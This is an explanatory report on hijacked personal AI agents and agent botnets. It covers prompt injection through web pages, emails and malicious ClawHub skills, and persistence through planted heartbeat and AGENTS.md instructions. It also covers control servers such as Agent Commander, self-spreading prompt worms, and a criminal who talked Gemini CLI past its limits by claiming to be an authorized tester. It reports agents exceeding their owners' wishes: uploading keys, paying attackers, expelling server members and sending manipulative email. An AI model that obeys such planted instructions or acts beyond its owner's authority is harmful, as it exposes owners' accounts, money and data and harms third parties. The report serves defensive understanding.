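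Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, with one exception. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the exception as text that users paste in themselves. The model has become harder to mislead through a web page, but easier to mislead when a user copies the page's text into the chat. Many owners would think it careful to paste a suspicious email into the chat and ask about it.

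An agent that wakes every half hour runs up a bill, which makes a cheap model tempting. In October, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that the small Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's bigger models against attackers who adapt their methods to coding and screen-operating agents. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan test, with most of the remaining weakness in operating a screen. An owner whose agent works only through the command line would therefore lose little protection by using Haiku. The tenfold gap in the table suggests that the choice of maker has mattered more, and the owner of a personal agent can change that in a configuration file.

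### Skills carry the owner's authority

A web page has to overcome any training the model has had against obeying tool output, but a skill doesn't, because the owner installed it for the agent to follow and OpenClaw trusts its instructions. A model that resists 99.8% of hidden orders on web pages will therefore follow a malicious skill much of the time, just by working as intended, unless the instructions are so blatant that it refuses.

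MITRE notes that third-party skills run with the agent's full privileges and can write directly to its lasting memory. It adds that, unlike older attacks, a skill's instructions can turn the system against itself. An ordinary malicious program has to find passwords and get around protections, but through a skill, an attacker can have the agent use the mailbox that the owner has already signed in to.

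In the first public test, researchers put a skill with a hidden malicious prompt on ClawHub, then called ClawdHub (MITRE case AML.CS0049, dated 26 January 2026). The skill let them run any code on the machine of a user who ran it. They also exploited weaknesses in the registry's programming interface to show how a skill could reach more than 4,000 downloads within an hour and so look trustworthy. That number is poor evidence of how many people would have run the skill, but it is a good reason not to choose skills by popularity. Krebs on Security attributes a similar ClawHub experiment to Jamieson O'Reilly, who had found the open control panels a few days earlier.

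Real attackers followed within days. In its February review of OpenClaw, MITRE rated compromise through add-on software as "realized", meaning that somebody has used it in actual attacks, and prompt injection through web content as "demonstrated".

### ClawHavoc and the competing counts

Koi Security, a company that examines software add-ons, gave the name ClawHavoc to the largest early campaign on ClawHub. The skills looked like useful tools, but their setup instructions called for an extra component. That component was malware, often Atomic macOS Stealer, which collects passwords and wallet keys from Apple computers. Reports differ on who ran the installer. Infosecurity Magazine described users running it, while Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the agent running it by following instructions. Both are plausible, because a person or an agent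 can follow setup instructions written in plain language.

Counts of malicious skills vary by source and date. Koi documented 341 in its first disclosure, and Paul McCarty counted 386 in the same weeks. Later reports put the campaign's total at 1,184. Bitdefender, an antivirus company, reported in early February that about 17% of the skills it had analyzed carried malicious code. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 public skills against a standard list of risks for language-model software, identified 49 as likely malicious, or just under 2%.

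The estimates range from 2% to 17% partly because they measure different things, though some of them may also conflict. Bitdefender looked at skills from the first few weeks, when the campaign was flooding a small registry. A running total includes skills the registry has since removed, while an audit of what is publicly available on a given day misses them. The threshold for "malicious" also varies. Counting skills exaggerates the number of attackers, because, as Unit 42 found, a single publisher had put identical malware into most of its catalog. For a person choosing a skill in February 2026, the risk was probably somewhere between the two percentages, and higher for anything to do with cryptocurrency trading.

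The audit is more useful for the range of harm it found. One skill collected full credit card details and made purchases on its own. Another took LinkedIn login details, including the secrets used to generate two-factor codes, and a third ran several Reddit accounts at once to manipulate votes while avoiding detection. Another wrote content chosen by the attacker into the agent's memory. Only some of these skills involve malware in the usual sense. The vote-manipulation skill is the most like a botnet, and it needed only an agent that follows instructions.

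None of these counts says how many machines ran a malicious skill.

### What the registry changed, and what still got through

In response to the February reports, ClawHub began to send published skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs at once, and to run its own scanner, ClawScan, which examines a skill's code. It blocks downloads of skills it flags as malicious. In June it added an analysis tool from the chip maker NVIDIA and documentation of what each skill does.

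Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks, and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported them, ClawHub deleted the skills and banned the accounts. Five is far fewer than the hundreds in February, which suggests that the screening stopped most of the crude copies, but these five are good examples of what it misses.

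Two of the five, posing as assistants for the trading site TradingView, installed password-stealing malware on Macs. They used nearly the same fake-component trick as more than 300 skills in the original campaign, but one received a "Pass" and the other no verdict. A third had a file so large that scanners didn't process it properly. JFrog, another security company, had exposed that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. The server behind the early campaign was still delivering malware more than three months after researchers first published its address.

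The other two skills contained little that an antivirus program could detect. One, money-radar, offered financial advice and told the agent to recommend products through links that earned its publisher a commission. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch the current product list from the publisher's website. The publisher could therefore change what every installed copy recommended without changing the skill, and a review at installation would have missed the later changes. Bots that fetch their orders from a control server work in much the same way. The last skill, letssendit, got agents to pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet as part of a scheme to drive up the price of a token.

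Unit 42 recommends checking who published a skill and reading its files line by line. This is realistic for a one-page skill, and it would have exposed money-radar, whose instructions were readable. It is less realistic for a skill with a 22-megabyte file, although that size is probably reason enough to reject a short helper. Owners can avoid the problem by writing their own skills for simple jobs, and an agent can usually draft them.

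### The Cline incident

An attack on Cline, a coding assistant that many developers have installed, combined injection with add-on software. According to Krebs on Security, which cites the security firm grith.ai, Cline's developers had set up Claude to read and handle new problem reports on GitHub. Any GitHub user could start a Claude session by opening a report, and nothing checked whether the report's title was hostile.

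On 28 January 2026 an attacker opened a report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a package from a particular GitHub repository. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into the process that builds Cline's nightly release, and it went out as an official update. Thousands of computers received a copy of OpenClaw, with full system access, that their owners had not asked for.

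This is the clearest observed case of a planted sentence leading to unwanted software on a large number of machines. The sentence gave the attacker a foothold in one automated workflow, and the other weaknesses let the attacker publish a release from there. The people who received the update had only kept their software current, and no hidden text had to mislead a model on their own computers. If the sorting agent had been able to read and label reports but not install anything, the title would probably have been harmless.

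The installations gave an agent with full system access to thousands of people who had no reason to update it, check its settings or look at what it was doing. Krebs on Security does not describe anyone giving these agents orders after installation, so the installations do not amount to thousands of bots.

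## How does an attacker keep control of a hijacked agent?

To turn one successful attack into a bot, an attacker needs something on the machine that survives a restart and a way to send it new orders. With a hijacked agent, a few sentences in a text file can replace the small program that ordinary malware uses for this.

### A program that polls, or a text that the agent rereads

Malware usually starts when the machine boots and contacts its control server at short intervals. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a simple script that checked its server for commands every five seconds, ran them and returned the output. Because the script ran commands exactly as received, an operator who had tested a command could expect it to do the same thing on every similar machine.

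In prompt-level control, the attacker plants instructions in a file that the agent loads at startup or on a schedule. The instructions tell the agent to visit a certain address, read the tasks listed there and carry them out. The tasks are in ordinary language, and the agent works out which commands they require. These visits resemble the agent's normal web browsing.

This kind of control is slower and less reliable than malware. An agent that wakes every half hour checks in 48 times a day, while a script that runs every five seconds checks in 17,280 times.

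In early 2026, HEARTBEAT.md was the obvious place for the planted text. Terra Security pointed out that OpenClaw treated anything in that file as trusted context, even text added by a skill. Newer versions no longer read the file, but attackers have other options. In February, Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* demonstrated an injection that connected the agent to an additional chat account controlled by the attacker, who could then send orders as ordinary messages. Zenity Labs also altered SOUL.md, the file that describes the agent's personality, and used a scheduled task to reinforce the change. If the owner undoes the change but misses the scheduled task, the task may restore it by the next day.

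### HiddenLayer's planted heartbeat

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes how HiddenLayer used a web page to establish a working control channel to an agent, a demonstration that MITRE catalogues as AML.CS0051. A user asked the agent to summarize the page, which contained forged reasoning that exploits the weakness Ye and colleagues measured. The agent then ran a command that downloaded the researchers' script, and OpenClaw did not ask the user for approval. The script added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md.

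From then on the agent visited the researchers' server every 30 minutes and carried out any tasks it found there. For the demonstration, the researchers also made it check in whenever the user greeted it. One task made the agent upload the file in which OpenClaw kept the owner's API keys and tokens in plain text.

The researchers already had full control of the machine when their script ran, and they note that they could have done anything malicious. A criminal in the same position could have installed ordinary malware, so the demonstration doesn't show that criminals would choose prompt-level control. The best reason to choose it is probably the agent's access to mail and chat accounts, which malware would have to be written to use.

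McCauley and colleagues attribute this persistence to OpenClaw's design, which builds part of the agent's base instructions from files that the agent itself can edit. One successful injection can therefore rewrite the rules for every later session. Secure systems try to keep instructions that a program will execute separate from data that it can change while running. The researchers propose adding a barrier that the agent can't bypass and requiring the owner to approve changes to the instruction files.

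### Agent Commander

In March 2026 Johann Rehberger, who had earlier got Claude to launch a conventional control program, built a control server that needs no such program. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* describes a dashboard where hijacked agents check in and collect tasks in natural language. Three products joined it:

- OpenClaw, through an email. The owner did not have to do anything, because the agent received notice of new mail automatically.
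- Kimi Claw, through a document that the user asked it to analyze.
- NanoClaw, through a website that it visited.

On OpenClaw, the planted instructions went into the heartbeat file. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so the injected text made the agent create a scheduled task instead. Rehberger could then ask an agent to look around its machine and report back. He also had OpenClaw open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to the dashboard.

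Hiding this from the owner worked "surprisingly well", because a heartbeat run can end without a message. Keeping control was harder. One agent eventually ignored the planted instructions entirely, and others followed them only in part. Once, an OpenClaw agent identified the backdoor some time after the injection, while condensing its daily notes into a memory file.

Failures like these would matter more for flooding a website than for stealing from mailboxes. A flood requires many machines to do the same thing at the same moment, and agents that drop out or improvise are poor at that. An operator stealing from mailboxes needs only some of the agents to succeed.

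The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more attacks, although Rehberger found reliable ways past it after some testing. NanoClaw did not specify a model by default, and the software fell back on a very old one, probably Claude Sonnet 3.5. This made the attack very easy, so its success is weak evidence about current models. Owners can recreate this weakness by giving the heartbeat a cheaper model to save money. Rehberger advises them to run it less often instead, and to monitor the agent's files for changes.

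He has not released the tool. He expects real attackers to need fewer check-ins than it uses. An agent with a long task could work for days and only occasionally leave its results somewhere, which would give a defender far less traffic to notice.

### A rulebook that somebody else could edit

An attacker can also plant a harmless text and make it harmful later. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break OpenClaw agents running on isolated servers. One participant persuaded Ash, an agent belonging to someone else, to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server it managed. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the document was on GitHub, where the participant could still edit it.

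The participant then added "holidays" with rules for how agents should behave on them. On Agents' Security Test Day, Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, so it sent one of them a manipulative email. Another holiday allowed it to send professional emails without asking permission. When the participant added a table of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including some of the researchers. It also gave another agent the link without anyone telling it to.

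A check of Ash's memory file would have found a link to a set of rules but not the rules themselves. The malicious money-radar skill relied on the same gap. However, Ash was less independent than a real bot. The participant had to remind it to look up which holiday it was, and heartbeats and scheduled jobs often failed to run in this study.

### ClawSwarm, the nearest observed case

The public project ClawSwarm is the closest thing to Agent Commander outside a demonstration. The security company Manifold drew attention to 30 skills on ClawHub, with about 9,800 downloads in total, that lead agents to this network. The agents register with ClawSwarm's server, report their abilities, create cryptocurrency wallets and check for tasks.

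Implexa's *ClawSwarm Agent Skill*, a copy of the main skill's text, describes the check-ins. The agent adds an entry to HEARTBEAT.md, and every 30 minutes it fetches a page written specifically for it and follows the instructions there. The network offers HBAR, the Hedera network's cryptocurrency, for completed tasks. It also pays 10 HBAR for recruiting another agent and 25 for mentioning ClawSwarm on other platforms.

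#### Did anyone mine anything?

The skill's rewards are payments for work and recruitment. Its text also lists a "compute exchange" among the ways to earn, but it contains no instructions for running one or for mining cryptocurrency.

The wallets are a more definite risk. ClawHub's *ClawSwarm Agent Wallet* warns that the skill's example prints the wallet's private key on the screen and stores it unencrypted. The Register reported that the key goes to the network's server, which would let the operator empty the wallet. ClawHub's overview doesn't mention the server.

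#### Did the owners consent?

How an attacker keeps control depends on the installed skill. ClawHub's *ClawSwarm*, a security audit of the main skill, concludes that it openly invites agents to join. But the skill's instructions are written for the agent to act on and include the promise "No approval needed", and its registration script sends a name taken from local files without asking the owner.

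Other skills made the connection less obvious. ClawHub's *Agent Treasury* describes a wallet tool by the same publisher with an embedded comment that advertises the network's registration address, which someone looking for a wallet manager would have no reason to expect. By contrast, a market-data skill passed its audit, and ClawHub's *Hedera Data API* (2026) lists joining ClawSwarm as an optional step in that skill.

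#### Is it a botnet?

ClawSwarm is structured like a botnet, but a botnet takes orders from an attacker, and the available accounts record no hostile order, so the term does not fit on present evidence. ClawHub's audit describes a "command-and-control pattern" because the people who run the server can change what every participating agent is told, long after anyone reviewed the skill. All 65 antivirus products that checked the skill found it clean. An intruder who took over the server would gain control of every agent that still checked in, even if the project had been honest.

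The number of such agents is probably much smaller than 9,800. The main skill's own description included the claim "66+ agents", and in April its registry page showed 450 downloads and two zeros that appear to be installation counts. Security scanners and sites that copy the registry also download skills, so downloads can exceed the number of agents using a skill.

### Instructions that copy themselves

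An attacker who has to hijack each agent separately will struggle to build a large botnet. A worm avoids this problem by copying itself from one victim to the next without human help. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes Morris II, an early worm for AI systems that consisted of a prompt hidden in an email. Each AI mail assistant that processed the email leaked data and forwarded the prompt.

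Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test on OpenClaw in *AgentWorm*, which first circulated as ClawWorm. They ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one physical machine and connected them through a simulated group chat. They infected one agent, which then tried to get a newcomer to add text to AGENTS.md, the file of operating rules that OpenClaw loads in every session. The text contained a task to perform at startup and a rule to pass the same text on to others.

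A trial succeeded only if the newcomer saved the text, performed the task after a restart and then passed the text on during an ordinary exchange. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The rate also depended on how the infected agent delivered the text.

| How the infected agent passed the text on | Success across five models | Average chain, out of 5 agents |
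|---|---|---|
| Recommended a malicious skill | 82% | 4.8 |
| Sent the text itself | 55% | 3.0 |
| Shared a link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 |

The chains were shorter when agents sent the text themselves because each model reworded it a little. After a few copies, an order from a coordinator read like a suggestion from a peer. A link or a skill avoids this by delivering the same text every time.

In all 90 trials in which the text was in AGENTS.md, it was still there after five restarts. The agents performed the task it described after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on the route. Rehberger's agents complied less often, perhaps because they ran for longer and did other work in between.

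#### Would it spread in the real world?

Zhang and colleagues project that the worm could infect about 95% of 40,000 OpenClaw installations if owners clean up only a few of the infected agents. They assume that each agent talks to five others in one round of exchanges. With Kimi-K2.5, the worm's success rate is 40%, so each infected agent would infect two others per round (5 × 0.40). Most infected agents would also stay infected, so their number would nearly triple each round at first.

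The model assumes five contacts per round, which is probably far too many for a personal agent that talks mostly to its owner. With one contact per round, the infection dies out if owners clean up half of all infected agents each round. Zhang and colleagues concede that people in real group chats might notice the odd requests and that other messages would dilute them. The researchers tested no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

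Written rules gave limited protection. The strictest set, which barred agents from changing their own files at the request of outsiders, cut the success rate from 65% to 37%. Restricting shell commands stopped the startup task, but the agents still saved the text and passed it on. The sandbox stopped the worm completely, because changes to AGENTS.md were deleted with the container when the session ended. None of 50 real configurations published on GitHub had the sandbox switched on.

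*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results for written rules. It planted a belief in one of six coding agents and measured whether the others adopted it and recorded it in their memory files. A brief warning in the base instructions made the agents almost immune. Even without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt a belief in the supremacy of AI over humans, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily.

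The two results are compatible because a strange ideology is easy to recognize from a warning, while the AgentWorm text looked like routine setup steps for a group. Zhang and colleagues also found that once the text was in AGENTS.md, the model gave it the same authority as the file's protective rules and tended to follow whichever was more specific.

The nearest example outside the laboratory is wake-up, a skill published on ClawHub. VirusTotal (2026) called it a "semantic worm" because its text encourages agents to spread it. Agents don't always comply. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent refused to broadcast a malicious message to others, even after a participant made more than 14 attempts with variations of fake authority tags and also tried hidden text and images.

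More recent worms depend less on a shared chat. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that spread between different agent programs through files that the agents reread, without any user action.

#### Worms that use a model to break in

A model can also do the hacking. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) uses a local open model to work out how to break into each new machine, and the victim doesn't need to be running an agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in fifteen week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them. It also used published security notices to exploit three flaws newer than its model.

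The researchers made this network vulnerable on purpose, so the success rate is weak evidence about well-kept servers. The design does remove a weakness of ordinary botnets, though, because infected machines with suitable graphics processors can run the model for later copies. The worm could therefore continue after defenders had shut down the attacker's own server.

### bandcampro, who had an agent run the botnet

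The July 2026 headlines about an AI botnet, including *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet* (Fadilpašić, 2026), were about a criminal who used an AI agent to control other people's computers without hijacking the agent itself. A Russian speaker known as bandcampro told Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, that he was an authorized security tester, and used it to run ordinary malware on eight computers in a dental clinic.

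Trend Micro obtained 200 of his session logs from 19 March to 21 April. Firewalls and antivirus software had begun to block connections to his old control server, so on 23 March he had the agent summarize the setup in a two-page guide. He then started a new session and told it, in Russian, to study the migration. Six minutes later, the agent had fixed two connection errors and had a new control server running on a rented machine.

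The six minutes cover only the server, and reconnecting the victims' machines took longer. When bandcampro returned from a break an hour and a half later, none of the clinic's computers had connected. The agent worked out that Cloudflare, which relayed the traffic, was splitting it between the old server and the new one, and told him to shut down the old one. He regained control of the computers two hours and forty minutes after he started, which is still quick for someone who wrote none of the code and did none of the debugging.

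He then ran the botnet in the same way. He might ask which machines were online or what files were on the doctor's computer, and the agent turned the question into commands for the malware. He could give orders in ordinary language without the unreliability that Rehberger ran into, because a model handled the orders only on his side and the clinic's computers received exact commands.

The whole operation fits into three text files totaling about 5 kilobytes, which another criminal could give to another agent. The operator can therefore rebuild quickly, so Trend Micro expects server takedowns to have less effect and advises defenders to keep watching for reconnection attempts. The malware was unremarkable, and an experienced developer could have written it within a day.

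Gemini refused some of bandcampro's requests. When he asked for a program that would scan the network and infect as many machines as possible, Gemini declined, even though he presented the target as a test system. In the logs, when he could not work around a refusal, he moved on to something else.

Other operators now avoid relying on their own account with a provider. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that Symantec, a security company, set up a decoy model server and received the full instructions for an attack agent with about 74 tools, including botnet control. The agent's operators had meant to use a stranger's model for the planning, at the stranger's expense.

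## What are hijacked agents and their servers used for?

A hijacked server gives a criminal processor time, a network address and whatever passwords and keys are on the machine. If an agent runs there, the criminal may also be able to act through the owner's accounts. Different criminal uses rely on different resources, and the evidence is much better for some uses than for others.

| Job | Resource | How it pays | Trace | Evidence by early December 2026 |
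|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining cryptocurrency | Processor | Coins | Constant processor load | Documented on servers running AI software |
| Scanning and attacking | Address | New victims, credentials to sell | Connections to many strangers, abuse complaints | Seen from OpenClaw servers, but it is unclear who ordered it |
| Spam and phishing | Ability to send mail, owner's mailbox | Fraud, fees from other criminals | Outgoing mail connections, bounced messages | Preparations seen on hijacked cloud servers, only expected on agent machines |
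| Relaying traffic as a proxy | Address, bandwidth | Rent | Long-lived tunnels, similar traffic in and out | Documented on other devices and cloud servers |
| Flooding targets | Bandwidth | Fees, extortion | Bursts of heavy outgoing traffic | Only expected on agent machines |
| Scraping and account takeover | Address, browser | Price data, theft from accounts | Repeated visits or logins at a few sites | Seen from OpenClaw servers, but it is unclear who ordered it |
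| LLMjacking | Model server, API key | Free use, resale | Jump in requests or in the bill | Documented on exposed model servers and company accounts |

### Mining

A miner runs calculations for a cryptocurrency network, which pays for them in new coins. Criminals who hijack servers usually mine Monero, because ordinary processors can mine it.

Akamai's *Decentralized Threat* describes an attacker who tried to install a cryptocurrency miner on a decoy model server. The malware limits the miner to half the processor's capacity, gives its processes names that resemble routine parts of Linux, and uses a scheduled job to restart the miner if it stops. It also lets the attacker run commands. Infected machines relay each other's traffic, so defenders have no single control server to block. The owner of a small server might still notice a constant load of 50%, which is unusual for a machine that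 mostly waits for messages.

The income from cryptocurrency mining can be small. Sysdig's *Attacker exploits misconfigured AI tool to run AI-generated payload* describes a 2025 case in which the attacker installed a miner and a program that hid it from the list of running processes. One of the attacker's two wallets held about $700. The other was a Monero wallet, whose balance outsiders can't see.

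Criminals still use hijacked servers to mine cryptocurrency. The PoeLLM botnet does this among other things, according to Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026). Help Net Security also reported that the attack agent whose instructions Symantec captured had been told to install miners. SentinelOne's *PCPJack* examines malware that spreads across cloud servers and steals credentials but installs no miner. SentinelOne expects its operators to profit from fraud, spam, extortion or the sale of access. Google expects criminals to prioritize LLMjacking over mining from now on, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

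### Scanning and attacking other machines

Scanning earns nothing directly. It finds the next server to infect, or a database with something worth selling.

The Hacker News' *GoBruteforcer Botnet Targets Crypto Project Databases by Exploiting Weak Credentials* (2026) describes a botnet in which a hijacked Linux server can guess passwords for databases and file services across the internet, store malware for other victims to download, or relay orders as a backup control server. The security company Check Point traced part of the botnet's success to deployment examples written by AI. Language models repeat common default usernames from old tutorials, and the attackers have those names on their list. An owner who lets an agent set up a database should therefore check which username and password it chose.

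HUMAN Security's *OpenClaw in the wild* (2026) reports that one exposed OpenClaw server ran a tool that guesses the names of files and folders on WordPress sites. HUMAN Security could see the requests but could not tell whether the owner or an intruder had started the tool.

Intruders also bring their own agents, so the victim doesn't need to be running one. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a break-in at an organization's cloud account, where the attacker built a group of agents from an AI coding chatbot and prepared instructions. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

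A suspected Chinese espionage group installed a downloadable AI model in cloud systems it had breached, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. The model ran on the victim's computing power, so the group sent no requests to an outside provider that could have noticed them and closed the account. A useful model needs far more hardware than a small rented server has, so this is mostly a risk for organizations.

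### Spam and phishing

The best-documented case of hijacked servers being used for mail involves PCPJack, the malware that installs no miner. Hunt.io's *PCPJack Hijacked 230 AWS, GCP, and Azure Servers* describes files that the operator had left on an open web server in March 2026. They included programs that install a tunnel on hijacked machines, so that somebody else's traffic could leave from the victim's IP address.

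A separate program checked every minute for new tunnels and tested each one by connecting through it to Gmail's mail-sending service and starting a mail session. It recorded the country and network of the tunnels that passed, and copied the list to another server every five minutes. Senders normally log in to this service, so whoever used the tunnels probably also needed mail accounts, and PCPJack steals credentials.

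The operator installed and started the tunnel on 230 servers in one run, using a version of the installer that no longer tested whether a server could send mail. The one recovered list of test results has five entries. Two had passed, and both led to the same machine at Microsoft. Security Affairs' *PCPJack Exposed* refers to 230 verified mail proxies, which is more than the recovered files show, though it also says that nobody knows what the network was used for. Hunt.io found the equipment for a large mailing operation but did not find any spam.

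There is also no sign that the 230 servers ran agents. The server that received the list presented a certificate from an issuer called "OpenClaw CA". Hunt.io took this as a link between parts of the campaign's infrastructure, but somebody may simply have been running OpenClaw on that server.

A hijacked agent can give a spammer the owner's own mailbox, which is more useful than a clean address because the owner's contacts trust the sender. The laboratory work on OpenClaw shows that outsiders can get an agent to send manipulative mail, but evidence of criminals doing this is hard to find. In February 2026, *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* (Cheek, 2026) listed the malicious activity that the security company Flare had confirmed around OpenClaw, which consisted of stolen API keys, intercepted messages and password-stealing malware.

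Some phishing campaigns use OpenClaw's name but not hijacked agents. In one, reported in The Block's *OpenClaw's rise draws phishing campaign targeting developers' crypto wallets*, criminals with fake GitHub accounts offered developers $5,000 in invented tokens and sent them to a copy of the project's website with a button that emptied their wallets.

### Proxies and floods

A proxy forwards other people's traffic, so a website receives the proxy's address instead of theirs. Home connections are the most valuable for this because website operators tend to distrust data center addresses and hesitate to block a household.

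Aisuru and its Android relative Kimwolf, which consists mostly of cheap TV streaming boxes, are two large recent botnets that sell this service. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Null-Route Over 550 Kimwolf and Aisuru Botnet Command Servers* (2026), Kimwolf infected more than two million Android devices. When it grew rapidly in October 2025, the researchers found nearly all the new bots for sale on a single proxy service. Criminals also rented infected devices to search the surrounding home networks for more victims. Both botnets also flood targets with traffic, so their operators can earn from one device in two ways.

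An agent on a Mac Mini at home has the kind of address these services sell, and it sits on the same network as the household's other devices. An agent on a VPS has a less valuable address but usually a faster connection, which makes it better suited to flooding a target with traffic. But the flooding would be easy to catch, since hosting companies watch for sudden heavy traffic and can disconnect the server.

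All of this is still only expected of agent machines. HUMAN Security, Flare and the bot-detection company DataDome each looked at abuse of OpenClaw in early 2026, and none of them reported a flood. Controlling an agent through prompts is a poor way to run a flood, but an intruder who installs ordinary malware on the server doesn't have that limitation. The lack of cases is probably due more to how easily criminals can get TV boxes than to any protection that agents have.

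### DataDome's scraping botnet

DataDome's *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* (March 2026) makes the strongest published claim that criminals already run OpenClaw servers as bots. DataDome, which sells bot detection to websites, used internet-scanning services to find servers with a fingerprint typical of OpenClaw, then compared them with the traffic that reached its customers.

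Most of the servers were at cheap cloud hosts, most often DigitalOcean. They were concentrated in South and Southeast Asia, with smaller clusters in the United States and Europe. Travel and retail sites were hit hardest. DataDome says the main aim was scraping, the bulk copying of prices, product listings and search results, but it also saw a "notable share" of account takeover attempts and payment fraud. In an account takeover, attackers usually try passwords stolen from one site on another, then spend whatever the account holds.

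The traffic was mostly crude. About half of all requests looked for vulnerabilities. Fewer than a quarter had connection details that looked like a normal browser's, and DataDome found other signals that contradicted those details. Only 10% of sessions tried to solve the small tests that websites use to check for a real browser. Many of the IP addresses were already in databases of known threats, while other traffic came through residential or internet-provider proxies.

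#### Who sent the requests?

A fingerprint shows that a server runs OpenClaw, but not whether an intruder has hijacked it. An owner who asks an agent to watch flight prices or look for a cheap graphics card will also produce repeated automated visits to travel and retail sites. A professional scraper might rent a server and install OpenClaw on it, and DataDome notes that cheap instances attract adversaries who want disposable infrastructure.

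DataDome calls the servers compromised but does not describe examining one. It reports no malware, control server or common operator, any of which would be better evidence of a botnet. A bad record in an address database doesn't prove that a server is compromised either, because cloud hosts reassign addresses and the record may come from a previous customer.

#### What was the traffic for?

The claim that scraping dominates is hard to reconcile with the finding that half of requests were vulnerability scanning. If both refer to requests, scraping must make up less than half, because the rest also includes account takeovers and fraud. The two statements could both be true if DataDome judged intent by session or by server, but it doesn't say whether it did. It also doesn't give the number of servers or requests.

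The choice of data affects the other results too. DataDome sees only its customers' traffic, and travel and retail companies have good reason to buy protection against scrapers. DigitalOcean sells a ready-made OpenClaw server, so it would probably rank high in any count of OpenClaw servers, hijacked or not.

Traffic sent through a proxy arrives with the proxy's address, so the researchers could not have connected it to an OpenClaw server by comparing addresses. They may have relied on other technical features. If the connection is right, it suggests that some operators found that their servers' own addresses looked too suspicious for scraping.

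#### A second look from a competitor

HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, studied traffic sent between 1 and 10 February 2026 by servers with public OpenClaw gateways. The company had high confidence that browsers controlled by OpenClaw produced most of this traffic. Some addresses sent requests very quickly. Others repeatedly opened articles on a popular news site through links labeled as if the visitor had come from social media, which makes a site's audience look larger and more natural than it is.

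This supports DataDome's main observation, that OpenClaw servers send abusive traffic, but not the claim that the servers were hijacked. In some cases HUMAN Security could not tell legitimate use from abuse, and it worries that agents let people with no security skills carry out attacks, which applies to owners at least as much as to intruders. Some of the servers DataDome counted may well have been hijacked, since many had no password, but neither study shows how many.

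### Spending the owner's money

An attacker can make money from an agent with a wallet without using the agent to attack anyone else. Unit 42 found ClawHub skills that inserted commission links or bought tokens to raise their price. SC Media's *Novel AI agent-powered crypto scam uncovered* describes a skill called bob-p2p that posed as a marketplace for programming services. Its publisher promoted it on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The skill made agents store the keys to their wallets in plain text, buy worthless tokens and send the payment to the attacker. An agent's owner may not notice these payments until the wallet is empty.

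### LLMjacking

In LLMjacking, the attacker uses only the model service, which requires no malware and often no software flaw. The model server Ollama has no password protection of its own. It accepts only local connections by default, but owners often change that. The model gateway LiteLLM accepts outside connections by default, and it accepts any key unless the owner sets a master key. To use an exposed model, an attacker only has to enter the server's address in an ordinary AI program.

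Zenity Labs set up decoys of both kinds and reported three cases from what it describes as March to May 2026, although the three dated incidents all fall on 19 and 20 March. These servers keep no memory between requests, so an attacker's program has to send its instructions, the conversation and the list of tools with each one. This let Zenity Labs read what each visitor was planning.

- On 20 March somebody sent an Ollama decoy the 140,000-character instructions of Strix, an agent that searches for security holes by itself. The target was a well-established French auction site. Repeated orders to retry suggested that a person was steering. Zenity Labs blocked the attempt.
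- On 19 March a visitor from another address first listed the models on an Ollama decoy, then sent it the tool list of HexStrike AI, a framework that lets an agent operate some 150 attack programs. No target followed.
- The same day, a third visitor connected OpenAI's coding agent Codex to a LiteLLM decoy that accepted a placeholder key. The instructions described an auditor with full legal authority who must not refuse or give warnings. Zenity Labs thinks the purpose was to analyze how websites protect themselves. The 18 requests contained only test messages such as "hello", and details in them led to the visitor's probable GitHub account.

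Strix and HexStrike AI also have legitimate users, but a tester with permission doesn't need a stranger's model. The cases show that attackers look for free models to run their tools, but they don't show a completed attack, because the servers were decoys. In June, Sysdig reported an attack tool running on an exposed Ollama server. According to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, the tool was still being tested and Sysdig didn't see it used against anyone.

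#### The resale market

Somebody with no attack in mind can sell the access. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, describe how a seller turned such servers into a product:

1. Automated scanners searched the internet for model servers without a password.
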